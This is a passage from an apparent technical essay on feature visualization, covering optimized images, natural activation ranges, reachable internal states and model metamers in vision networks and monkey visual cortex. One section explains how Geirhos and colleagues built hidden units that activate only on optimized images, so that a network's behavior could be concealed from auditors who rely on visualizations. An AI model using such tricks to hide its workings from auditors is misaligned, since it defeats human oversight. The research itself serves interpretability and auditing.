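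In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized stimulus raised the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, to roughly four times its value for a portrait photograph. The prediction came from a system that joins V-JEPA 2, a video model built on a vision transformer, to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity. The comparison used only one photograph, converted to grayscale and repeated for 64 frames, and the best of a million portraits might come much closer to the optimized stimulus. The ratio also describes a predicted brain response, not the activation of a unit inside V-JEPA 2.

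### Neurons in the monkey visual cortex

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) tested optimized images on living neurons. They used an artificial network to design images for V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, and report that these images pushed the targeted sites beyond their naturally occurring activity. A site is whatever a single electrode records, which may include more than one neuron.

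The natural sample consisted of 640 grayscale pictures, each showing a computer-rendered object on an unrelated background. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, describes 64 objects in eight categories, including faces, chairs and fruits. The monkeys saw each picture 31 to 51 times, and the researchers averaged the responses.

In an earlier report on two monkeys, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018) fitted a model that predicts each site's firing rate from the activations in a middle layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. They needed the model because they could not compute a gradient through the brain itself. They made five images per site, each by starting from different random pixels and running 700 steps of gradient ascent to maximize the predicted rate. On later days they showed these images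 to the monkeys and recorded from the same sites. They also showed 25 fixed pictures every day to put the recordings on a common scale and to check that each electrode was still picking up the same signal.

At 41 of the two monkeys' 62 reliable sites, at least one of the five images produced a higher firing rate than any of the 640 natural pictures. The other 21 stayed within their natural range, in three cases because the search had found no promising image to show. If optimized images typically exceeded the natural maximum tenfold, as in InceptionV1, very few sites would have stayed within their natural range. The natural maximum should also have been easy to exceed, since it came from a small sample with only eight kinds of objects.

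Several differences between the experiments could explain the smaller effect:

- Neurons have a ceiling. After each spike a neuron needs about a millisecond to recover, and other neurons also hold it back. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, describe the usual view that broad inhibition normalizes activity across a population. In an artificial unit, the weighted sum before the ReLU can keep growing for as long as the inputs allow.
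- The search maximized the model's prediction, and some of what it found may have been errors in the model. Even between artificial networks, optimized images often carry over poorly, as Fel and colleagues found.
- Chance favors the natural pictures. The highest of 640 noisy averages is probably somewhat above the true natural maximum, while the optimized images had only five attempts to beat it.
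- A site has one firing rate and no grid to average over. The fairer comparison is therefore with the goldfish unit's ratio of 1.8.

Of these, only the ceiling would limit every possible image. The others concern how the researchers searched and measured, so a better model or more attempts might push more sites past their natural maximum. Even so, the images were certainly permitted inputs, because they appeared on a real screen in front of a real eye.

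Newer experiments use the neuron's responses instead of the model to guide the search. Wang and Ponce recorded from three areas of the macaque visual system: V1, the first cortical stage; V4; and PIT, a later stage. They chose the next images based on each site's firing rate. The table counts the searches that raised the firing rate significantly.

| Area | DeePSim (textures) | BigGAN (objects) |
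|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The choice of generator mattered a great deal in V1 and V4, as it did in the artificial networks, but hardly at all in PIT. These counts of successful searches are not evidence that the neurons left their natural range, because Wang and Ponce called a search successful if the firing rate rose above its level for the first images in that search. Those first images were not the best of a large natural sample.

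Karantzas and colleagues used a large natural sample, but mostly on models of neurons. They trained networks to predict the responses of individual neurons in V1 and V4 and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons with good predictions. They focused on those that respond in a graded way to most images. For each neuron, they made optimized images and also searched 1.2 million photographs for the ones that drove it most strongly, with every image set to the same overall contrast within the part of the picture the neuron sees. They then scored the images with a second, independently trained model, so that errors specific to the first model would not inflate the results. Compared with 200,000 natural images, both the optimized images and the selected photographs ranked in the top percentiles. This suggests that optimized images are strong stimuli even without an advantage in contrast. But percentiles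 don't measure how far the optimized images exceed the natural range, because an image that produces a stronger response than every photograph gets the same rank whether that response is 1 percent higher or ten times as high.

### What lies above the natural maximum

The second premise doesn't depend on any particular ratio. A single permitted image that activates a unit above its natural maximum shows that inputs can exceed that maximum. Searches have found such images in nearly every network layer that Xiao and Kreiman tested and at about two-thirds of the V4 sites. The natural maximum describes only the sampled images, so natural data underestimate what inputs can reach.

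Activation limits taken from data, such as those Casper and colleagues used for clipping, can be too narrow for a single unit, because some input may take the unit well past them. The same limits can also be too wide for several units together, as in the two-pixel network.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, hid a second computation in a network by making it active only above the natural maximum. They added it to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The computation responds to a mixture of the unit's original pattern and an unrelated pattern the researchers chose. It also includes a negative constant, which they set using the highest activation that natural images had produced in the added computation. With photographs, the response plus this constant stays below zero, the ReLU outputs zero, and the unit behaves exactly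 as before. A search for the unit's maximum drives the sum above zero, and the chosen pattern then dominates the image.

The trick works only if photographs stay below the threshold and optimized images cross it. It worked for all 512 units in the layer, which produced nearly identical optimized images, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs did not change. This shows that a network can behave strangely above its natural range without any sign of it in its accuracy on photographs. It is not evidence that ordinary networks do so, because Geirhos and colleagues built this one to behave that way.

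## What else happens in the network when one neuron is maximized

Activation maximization optimizes an image to raise one unit's activation and doesn't constrain the other units. The image still determines every unit's value, including all 802,816 in InceptionV1's largest layer. The resulting activation state can be unnatural because one value is outside its natural range, as with the tenfold excess in InceptionV1, or because no natural image produces that combination of values, even if each value is ordinary on its own. Unnatural combinations matter more for the third premise, which is about whole states.

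### Ordinary values in a new combination

The two-pixel network can illustrate this with slightly more varied natural data. Suppose that in natural pictures the first pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the second pixel equals the first in some pictures and is black in the others. Then A ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 and B from 0 to 0.6. A unit in the next layer computes A + B.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | A + B | Remark |
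|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | brightest natural picture with equal pixels |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | brightest natural picture with a black second pixel |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | permitted, but not natural |

The last input gives A = 1.2 and B = 0.4, each within its natural range. But no natural picture produces this pair, because natural pictures have either equal pixels, which give B = 0, or a black second pixel, which gives A = B. The next layer outputs 1.6 for this pair, a third above its natural maximum.

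If an optimized image activates a late unit more strongly than every photograph in a sample, it must also put each earlier layer into a state that none of those photographs produced. Let h(x) be the state of an earlier layer, and let the late unit compute its activation from that state, so that a(x) = g(h(x)). Two images with the same h have the same a, so images with different activations must differ in h. This applies to the goldfish unit, whose optimized image activated it more strongly than any of 1.4 million photographs. But a new photograph would usually produce a new state too, and the argument doesn't show how large or how strange the difference is.

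### Images stopped at natural activation levels

Borowski and colleagues removed the excess activation by stopping each run once the channel's activation roughly matched that for the photographs that activated it most. The activations for the two kinds of image were then indistinguishable, but the optimized images still looked no more like photographs than the fully optimized ones did, and they showed hardly any meaningful features.

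This is less surprising because each search starts from noise, and the channel's activation can reach a natural value long before the picture contains anything recognizable.

The match may even hide a difference within the channel, because Borowski and colleagues averaged over the channel's grid. Suppose a photograph produces the values 10, −4, −3 and −1 at four positions, and an early-stopped optimized image produces 0.5 at all four. Both average 0.5, but after the ReLU the next layer receives one strong signal from the photograph and four weak ones from the optimized image.

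Borowski and colleagues did not measure the rest of the layer, so their images are only indirect evidence of an unnatural combination of activations. An image can look strange to people and still produce a fairly ordinary state, since networks discard much of the information in an image. The images do show that bringing a unit's activation back to its natural level does not make the image natural.

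A classifier that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell photographs from images produced by activation maximization supports this. For each of InceptionV1's 1,000 output units, they ran 35 searches and saved 15 images per search, from early steps to late ones. On images for units it had not seen in training, the classifier correctly identified 99.31 percent of the search images and 99.66 percent of the photographs. Search images are therefore easy to tell apart from photographs even early in the search. But the classifier was a separate network that worked from the pixels, so its accuracy doesn't show what happens inside InceptionV1 when it processes the images.

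### Comparing the layers of InceptionV1

In a second experiment, Geirhos and colleagues examined InceptionV1's own layers. They maximized units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. They reasoned that if an image optimized for a cat class showed what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

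For each layer, they listed the activations that two images produced and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the lists, which depends only on how the values rank. Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computation, so they chose ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each, and compared a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out images that the network misclassified.

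They then rescaled the correlations. Let r be the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class. With r_same for pairs of photographs from one class and r_diff for pairs from different classes, the score is

(r − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

A score of 1 means that optimized images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that optimized images resemble those photographs only as much as photographs of other classes do. For example, if r_same were 0.30, r_diff 0.20 and r 0.22, the score would be 0.2.

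The similarity score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third, near the unit the search maximized. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

The tenfold excess cannot explain the low scores by itself, because multiplying every activation in a layer by ten leaves their order unchanged. The low scores reflect differences in which activations are high relative to the others. In photographs, a strong response from a cat unit at the end of the network occurs together with a cat-like pattern in the middle. The optimized images produce the strong response without that pattern, so inputs can reach more combinations of middle-layer states and final outputs than one would expect from photographs.

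This supports the weak version of the inference from units to states, but a score of 0 doesn't show that a state is unnatural. A photograph of an airplane would also score about 0 against photographs of cats, and its activation state is natural. In the middle layers, the optimized images might resemble photographs of some other kind. They can't match the airplane photograph exactly, because the later layers would then produce the same output as for the airplane, but a small difference might be enough to change that output. To measure how unnatural the middle-layer states are, one would have to compare them with those of the nearest photographs of any class.

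The rescaling can also magnify small gaps. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which photographs of all classes share, so r_same and r_diff may be close together there. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers in which the two differed by less than 0.01, but the rescaling still stretches a difference of 0.02 to fill the whole scale. They put more weight on the middle and later layers, where low scores are harder to explain away because earlier research had found units for parts of objects there.

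A reviewer asked whether the optimized images scored low because they came from outside the training distribution. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models lose roughly 10 to 15 percent accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than the optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar photographs therefore don't lose their within-class similarity the way the optimized images do. But these baselines compare photographs within each new collection, so they don't measure how far the new photographs are from ImageNet's.

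The experiment covers about a hundred images, optimized by one search method for the output units of one network. It is good evidence that the states these images produce differ from those of the matching photographs. It cannot show that inputs can reach any chosen combination of states, because the search maximized only the output and had no target for the middle layers.

### Behavior that natural data never trigger

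A state that photographs never produce may set off computations that are otherwise inactive. The altered ResNet-50 from the previous section is an example, since it contains a computation that becomes active only above the natural maximum. Geirhos and colleagues also tested it on photographs from other collections, 10,000 from ImageNet-V2 and 5,878 from NINCO, and it made exactly the same predictions as the original network.

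If those 10,000 images are a random sample of their kind and none reveals a difference, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such images would reveal one. This bound does not apply to optimized images, nearly all of which trigger the hidden computation. Testing more photographs of the same kind would lower the bound but would not show how the network behaves with optimized images.

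The altered ResNet-50 is only an example, but Geirhos and colleagues proved a general result for a related design. If the images a search passes through never coincide with natural images, there is a network with a unit that matches one chosen function on all natural images and a different one on all images from the search. When they built such units into InceptionV1, the optimized images for the output units matched the wrong classes, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They point out that a company could in principle use such units to hide a model's behavior from an auditor who relied on optimized images.

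Like the ResNet-50, this network was built deliberately, and both tricks rely on a fixed search method. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a search that raises a unit only to a chosen level, rather than as high as possible, might avoid the hidden computation in ResNet-50. They also acknowledge that once people know a trick, they can easily develop a way to detect it.

### How little a maximum determines

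Geirhos and colleagues proved that, in general, the images that maximize and minimize a unit do not determine how it behaves in between. In their setup, an analyst knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, and has to predict the activation on a new image. Guessing the midpoint every time is never wrong by more than half the range, and for neural networks in general, no other strategy has a better guarantee.

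The proof uses pairs of functions that share the same extremes. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0 at x = 0, and the maximum is 10 at x = 1. These two functions fit:

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late riser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Early riser | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The analyst has the same information in both cases, so must make the same prediction. At x = 0.5, one function is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum. The analyst can't tell whether the value there is closer to the top or the bottom, and any prediction is wrong by at least 5 for one of the functions.

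Both functions consist of straight segments, never fall as x increases, and are simple enough for a small ReLU network to compute exactly, so knowing in advance that a function has these properties would not help determine it from its extremes. Knowing that it is convex (never curves downward) helps a little, but the unavoidable error is still at least a quarter of the range. In the cases that Geirhos and colleagues consider, the extremes determine the whole function only if it is constant or is a straight line with a single input.

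A limit on steepness can help more. Both functions in the table rise at a rate of 20 along their steepest segment. If the analyst knew that the rate never exceeded 12, the value at x = 0.5 could be at most 0 + 6 = 6, counting from the minimum, and at least 10 − 6 = 4, counting from the maximum. The possible error would shrink from 5 to 1. A limit of 20 or more would allow both functions again, so it would not reduce the error.

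These are worst-case results. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces functions that mislead in this way. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people who saw optimized images predicted activations better than chance. Their task was easier than the one in the theorem, because they only had to choose between a photograph with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low activation. Simpler units may also be easier to predict. Among 84 units in InceptionV1, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of a search. The correlation was modest (−0.36), and a second measure of simplicity showed no significant relationship.

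The same reasoning applies to test data. Testing on a set of photographs shows how the network behaves on a finite number of inputs, and an optimized image adds one more. Conclusions about other inputs require further knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply the network's response can change between similar images, or a bound that holds for all permitted images. A developer can always run the network on a particular strange image to see how it responds, but good performance on photographs does not determine that response in advance.

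### Natural-looking images from better searches

The strange states may have been an artifact of crude searches if a better search finds images that activate a unit and look natural. Several groups have made progress on this with newer visualization methods, and some of their measurements cover the network's internal states as well as the images' appearance.

Fel and colleagues measured the distance between images optimized for a class and real photographs of that class in a network's intermediate layers. They compared MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural images, with the older Fourier method and a search over pixels.

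| Network | MACO | Fourier method | Pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |

MACO's images were 19 to 40 percent closer to photographs than the Fourier method's, so a better search can make the internal states less strange as well as the picture. The comparison doesn't include the distance for an ordinary photograph, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. A second score uses the last layer of a separate classifier to compare the optimized images as a group with photographs as a group. By that measure, MACO improved on the Fourier method by only 2 to 8 percent.

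VITAL goes further by making natural activations part of its objective. Görgün and colleagues report that its images remain understandable on newer architectures, including vision transformers, where most other methods struggle. But VITAL compares a sorted list of activations for each channel separately, so an unnatural combination of activations can still produce matching lists. Suppose a channel for eyes and a channel for fur each have one strong activation in a photograph, at the same position. A generated image could put the eye in one corner and the fur in another, and both sorted lists would still match. Later layers in the matching objective might penalize such an image. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested, including their own, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

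Zhou and colleagues studied 100 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Each feature is a number that a small auxiliary network computes from the model's activations. Images from their diffusion method activated these features at an average of 16.2, and MACO's images at 16.5. The diffusion images scored 0.58 on an automated measure of image quality, against 0.42 for MACO's. Images that look quite natural can therefore activate a feature about as strongly as images that look artificial.

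That is a reason to reject the idea that strong activation requires a strange image, at least at the activation levels found in photographs. The strange states are still reachable, though, because a regularizer changes which images the search visits but not the network f or the set of permitted inputs X. The reachable set f(X) therefore stays the same, and feeding one of the old images to the network still produces the same state as before.

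Zhou and colleagues' sampling rule makes the omission explicit. Their method aims to draw each image x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(βs(x)),

where p(x) is the image's probability under a model of natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly activation counts. If p(x) is zero, the method never draws the image, however large s(x) is. If p(x) is merely tiny, the image needs an enormous activation to compensate. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that relying on natural images may miss evidence that looks unnatural but matters to the model.

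What else happens in the network when one neuron is maximized can depend on which inputs are permitted. If the permitted inputs are camera images of ordinary scenes, a search restricted to natural-looking images may approximate that set better than an unrestricted search.

### Networks with adversarial training

Adversarial training is a more serious reply because it changes the network. Inputs may no longer reach states that they could reach before training. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns appear less often in images optimized for adversarially trained networks.

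Geirhos and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with small adversarial changes, up to 4/255 in each color value. Its activations for optimized images and for photographs were closer together than the ordinary network's. For some units, certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the optimized images did. This fits the result about steepness, because networks trained this way tend to compute functions that rise less sharply.

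The images were still easy to tell from photographs. The classifier trained to recognize search images from InceptionV1 was 99.19 percent accurate on this network too, without retraining. Geirhos and colleagues could also still add computations triggered by optimized images. Because the activation ranges now overlapped, they had to set the threshold at the 99th percentile of natural activations instead of the maximum, and accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 63.92 to 63.78 percent.

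Adversarial training may not remove the unnatural states altogether, for two reasons. First, a change of 4/255 is about 1.6 percent of a color value's range, so the training covers only images very close to each photograph. A search that starts from noise passes through images much farther away, where the training gives no direct guarantee. Second, when a photograph activates a unit more strongly than the optimized image does, the search has missed the maximum, since the photograph is itself a permitted input. Part of the narrower gap may therefore come from searches that perform worse on adversarially trained networks.

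Starting each search from the photograph that activates the neuron most, and keeping the best image found, would help separate the two explanations, because the result could never fall below that photograph's activation. If the search still exceeded the natural maximum by little or nothing, that would strengthen the case for a smaller reachable range, although only an upper bound on the activation over all permitted images could prove it.

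## From one neuron to a whole activation state

A search that maximizes one unit does not constrain the other units in the layer, so it cannot show whether an input can set the whole layer to chosen values. In the two-unit network, each unit could reach its maximum, but no input could bring both units to their maximums at once. One can assess how serious this problem is in a real layer by comparing the number of units with the number of pixel values, or by choosing a complete activation state and searching for an image that produces it.

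### More activations than pixel values

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. InceptionV1's first layer turns it into a grid of 112 × 112 positions with 64 channels, or 802,816 activations. These can't all vary freely, because the layer computes them all from the same 150,528 numbers.

If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off in a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs, each activation is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. The states then form a flat piece with at most 150,528 dimensions, which has no volume in a space of 802,816 dimensions, just as a sheet of zero thickness has no volume in a room. The number of on-off patterns is enormous but finite, so all the sheets together still have no volume. Normalization steps bend the sheets but don't thicken them. If we picked a state at random from the box spanned by the units' separate ranges,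 the probability that some image produces exactly that state would be zero.

The sheets could have zero volume and still be packed so densely that one passes close to every point, so zero volume alone doesn't show that a typical state is far from every reachable one. But in the first layer we can work out the distance. Before the ReLU, the layer computes a single weighted sum per unit, so all reachable states lie on one flat piece. Suppose we start from a reachable state and move a distance of 1 in a random direction. On average, at most 150,528/802,816 = 0.1875 of the squared distance lies along the flat piece. The nearest reachable state is therefore typically at least √(1 − 0.1875) ≈ 0.90 away, so even the best possible image reduces the distance by only about a tenth. Limits on pixel values can only increase the remaining distance.

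The layer's 64 filters move across the image two pixels at a time, so each new position adds 2 × 2 pixels, or 12 color values, and produces 64 activations. If each filter covers a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, the 64 activations at one position are computed from 147 color values and may well be independent of one another. The constraints appear between neighboring positions, whose patches overlap, so a researcher who studied one position at a time could miss them.

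The number of pixel values is not always the right number to compare with. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, list the sizes of several stages of CaffeNet:

| Stage | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Image | 154,587 |
| Conv2 (second convolutional layer) | 186,624 |
| Norm2 (normalization after Conv2) | 43,264 |
| Conv3 (third convolutional layer) | 64,896 |
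| Pool5 (last pooling layer) | 9,216 |
| FC7 (second fully connected layer) | 4,096 |

Conv3 has fewer units than the image has pixel values, but more than the 43,264 numbers it receives from Norm2, so its reachable states also have zero volume. The same is true of any stage that is wider than an earlier one.

In a late layer with 1,024 units, counting dimensions no longer rules out a reachable set with volume, as long as no earlier stage is narrower. But it doesn't prove that the set has volume, since two of the units might always be equal, for example. After a ReLU, the set can have volume only if some image makes every unit positive at once. Otherwise, all the reachable states lie on the boundary of the space of nonnegative activations, which has no volume.

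One direct check is to compute, at one image, the gradient of each of the 1,024 activations with respect to the pixels. If no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, small changes to the image can move the state in any direction, and the reachable set contains a small solid region around that state. This assumes that the image is not already at the limits of its pixel values and that no ReLU is exactly at its threshold. The check would not show how far the region extends, which someone who wants to set the layer to arbitrary values needs to know.

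### Recovering a photograph from its activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, searched for images that match a whole activation state. They passed a photograph x₀ through a close copy of AlexNet and recorded the state t = f(x₀) of one layer. Then they started from random noise and used gradient descent to minimize

‖f(x) − t‖² / ‖t‖² + penalties.

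The first term is zero only if every activation in the layer matches its target. The penalties discouraged extreme pixel values and sharp differences between neighboring pixels. The experiment covered 100 ImageNet photographs that the network had not seen in training and all 20 of the network's layers, counting steps such as ReLU and pooling separately.

They measured the remaining error by dividing the distance between the reconstruction's state and the target by the average distance between the states of two photographs. At an error of 10 percent, the reconstruction's state was one tenth as far from the target as two photographs' states are from each other on average.

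| Layer | Error with the weakest smoothness penalty | Error with a penalty 100 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 25.7% |
| Second fully connected | 12.8% | 17.1% |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The original photograph would have given an error of exactly zero in every row, so these errors come from the penalties and from searches that stopped before finding the best image, not from unreachable states. When the target is an invented state that may have no preimage, an error of 10 or 15 percent would therefore be only weak evidence that the state is unreachable, since this method leaves errors of that size even when an exact preimage exists.

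Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the first few layers as essentially an invertible code of the image. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers still looked like the photograph, though they grew blurrier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers showed similar parts in different arrangements. For example, a picture of a flamingo produced several flamingos at different positions and sizes. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the penalty, the states still matched very accurately, but the images hardly resembled natural ones.

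Counting dimensions helps explain why. Near a given image, the 4,096 activations of a layer like FC7 can respond to at most 4,096 independent changes in the pixels. Since the image has 154,587 pixel values, it can change in at least 150,491 independent directions without changing the layer's state, to a first approximation. The first convolutional layer has more activations than the image has pixel values, so it may have no such directions. Early layers can therefore distinguish nearly all images even though no image can reach most of their activation space, while many images can produce the same state in a late layer.

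Late layers keep a lot of information about ordinary photographs. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from activations. That network recovered colors and rough contours from late layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. But a network trained on photographs tends to produce photograph-like images, so its output gives little idea of how many other images would produce the same state.

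### Giving one photograph the activations of another

Sabour and colleagues asked how little an image has to change for a network's internal state to match the one produced by a completely different picture. They took two photographs, a source and a guide, and looked for an image whose state in a chosen layer was as close as possible to the guide's. No color value could differ from the source by more than a fixed amount, usually 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, so the result still looks like the source to a person.

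Their measure is the distance from the altered image's state to the guide's, divided by the distance from the source's state to the guide's. It starts at 1 and would reach 0 for a perfect match. For CaffeNet, the averages were:

| Largest allowed change per color value | Conv2 | FC7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A nearly invisible change to one photograph (the source) removed 88 percent of the FC7 distance between it and an unrelated photograph (the guide). Sabour and colleagues tested more than 20,000 pairs at this layer, and even with the change limited to 5, more than 80 percent of the distance remained in only 0.1 percent of pairs. In a test of 100 random pairs with a limit of 10, CaffeNet never assigned the altered image to the source's class, and it chose the guide's class 95 percent of the time.

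This is far more control than activation maximization demonstrates. The search had to bring 4,096 activations close to specified values at once while changing one image only very slightly. It also depended on the network's nonlinearity. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the resulting images never got closer than 0.8.

The higher ratios in Conv2 show that small changes to the source don't get very close to the guide's state there. They don't show that the state is harder to reach in general, since the guide itself produces it. The number of units in a layer doesn't explain the difference well either. Norm2 has less than a quarter as many units as Conv2 but the same ratio, 0.66, with a limit of 10. The search also came closer in Conv3 than in Norm2, although Conv3 is larger.

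Part of the effect seems to come from the architecture. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random orthonormal weights, which keep a layer from stretching some directions much more than others, the average FC7 ratio with a limit of 10 was again 0.12. But the method often failed on handwritten digits unless the changes were visible, and at FC7 after CaffeNet was trained further on a narrower set of pictures. These failures concern only images close to the source, so they don't show that any state is unreachable.

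To test whether the matched states were natural, Sabour and colleagues compared them with the states of photographs near the guide and found nothing unusual. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors at FC7. An analyst looking at one layer's activations would take the altered image for an ordinary picture of the guide's kind.

Looking at several layers would give it away. They counted the units that were active for the source, the altered image or both, and computed the share that were active for both:

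| Layer | Active units in common with the source |
|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% |
| Third convolutional | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% |
| FC7 | 12% |

The early activations are much like the source image's, and the late ones are much like the guide image's. An ordinary photograph of a dog would not have the early activations of a car. Inputs can thus combine early and late states that don't normally occur together, as the optimized images in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment did, even when the late state is entirely typical. This extends the weak version of the third premise from single units to large groups.

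### Noise with the activations of a photograph

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) removed the requirement that the image look like anything recognizable. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. A *model metamer* produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at one stage of a network.

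For each target, Feather and colleagues started from noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent, keeping pixel values in the usual range and using no regularizer. They set the gradient of the target layer's ReLU to 1 everywhere during the search to avoid the flat regions where activation maximization also gets stuck. The forward pass still used the real ReLU, so this change did not distort the activations they measured.

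A successful match had to meet two conditions. The two states had to be closer, on each of three measures, than expected from a distribution of a million random pairs of training examples, and the network had to assign the metamer to the same category as the original. The matches were usually much better than this, with correlations close to 1, but they were still not exact. A correlation of 0.99, for instance, leaves a difference about 14 percent as large as the variation among the activations.

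Researchers made metamers for ten vision networks and asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. People did well on metamers from early stages, because the search had nearly reproduced the original picture. They did about as well as guessing (1 in 16) on metamers from the latest stages, while the networks classified these as reliably as the originals. Many of these images looked like noise. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

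How strange an image looks is therefore a poor guide to how unusual the state it produces is. A late-stage metamer can look like noise and still produce a state very close to that of a photograph. Finding out whether a state is unusual requires measuring the activations. Measuring them at one stage may not be enough, since Feather and colleagues found that activations at the stages before the matched one generally differed from those for the original image.

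Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize, though late-stage metamers remained harder to recognize than natural images. This fits the finding of Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, that the activations of adversarially trained networks are approximately invertible, so that a good picture of the original image can be recovered from them. A map is *injective* if it never sends two inputs to the same state, so the state determines the input. An injective map can still miss nearly all of the state space, as a first layer with 802,816 activations can. Being able to recover x₀ from f(x₀) therefore doesn't mean that every state is produced by some input.

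### Targets that no photograph has produced

In the experiments on reconstruction, matching and metamers, the target was f(x₀) for some photograph or recording x₀. Since x₀ is a permitted input, f(x₀) was already known to be reachable. Finding another input with nearly the same state shows that many inputs lead there, but it adds hardly anything to what we know about which states are reachable. It also doesn't test the strong version of the third premise, which concerns combinations of values that nobody has seen.

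A fairer test would use invented targets. One could build a state by taking each unit's activation from a different photograph, so that every activation would be within its natural range and only the combination would be new. For comparison, one could run the same search on states taken from single photographs, where a perfect match certainly exists. If the search left an error of 12 percent for the natural targets and 60 percent for the invented ones, that would be fairly good evidence, though not proof, that the invented states are far from anything inputs can produce. If the errors were similar, the strong version would look much more plausible for that layer.

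*Feature Visualization* goes part of the way by searching along directions in activation space. A direction is a list of weights v₁, …, vₙ, and the search maximizes

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ,

where a₁, …, aₙ are the activations. Maximizing one unit is the special case in which a single weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Feature Visualization* also tries random weights, and reports that the resulting images often seem interpretable, though less often than those for single neurons. The examples it shows are ones that the authors picked by hand for being interpretable.

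Maximizing activation along random directions can in principle reveal constraints that maximizing single units misses. In the two-unit network, the separate maxima of 2 for A and 1 for B don't rule out the state (2, 1). But the maximum of A + B is 2, so the network can't reach that state, where the sum would be 3. This inference requires true maxima, and a gradient search gives only lower bounds on them.

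Even the true maximum in every direction would determine only the smallest convex shape that contains all the reachable states, and that shape can include states that no input reaches. For example, the three edges of a triangle have the same maximum in every direction as the filled triangle, so the maxima can't be used to tell whether the states inside are reachable.

*Feature Visualization* also optimizes images for two neurons together to see how they interact. The image alone is weak evidence that both neurons can be highly active at once, because a high sum can come from one neuron. A sum of 10 might mean activations of 5 and 5, or 10 and 0. Maximizing the lower of the two activations would be a better test. It would still cover only two neurons, and *Feature Visualization* points out that hundreds of directions interact in a real network.

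Bashivan and colleagues tried to push the activity of single sites in monkey visual area V4 as high as possible, and they also tried to put a whole group of sites into an artificial state. In this state, which they call "one hot", one site is highly active and all the other recorded sites stay at their baseline, defined as their response to images of random pixels. Many of the sites respond to overlapping parts of the visual field, so an image that excites one can easily excite its neighbors.

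The search again used the model that predicts each site's firing rate. Combining their results for the two monkeys gives the following counts:

| Outcome | One site as high as possible | One site high, the others at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Search failed within the model | 3 of 62 | 21 of 62 |
| Target site exceeded 95% of its natural maximum | 54 of 62 | 33 of 62 |
| Target site exceeded its natural maximum | 41 of 62 | 19 of 62 |

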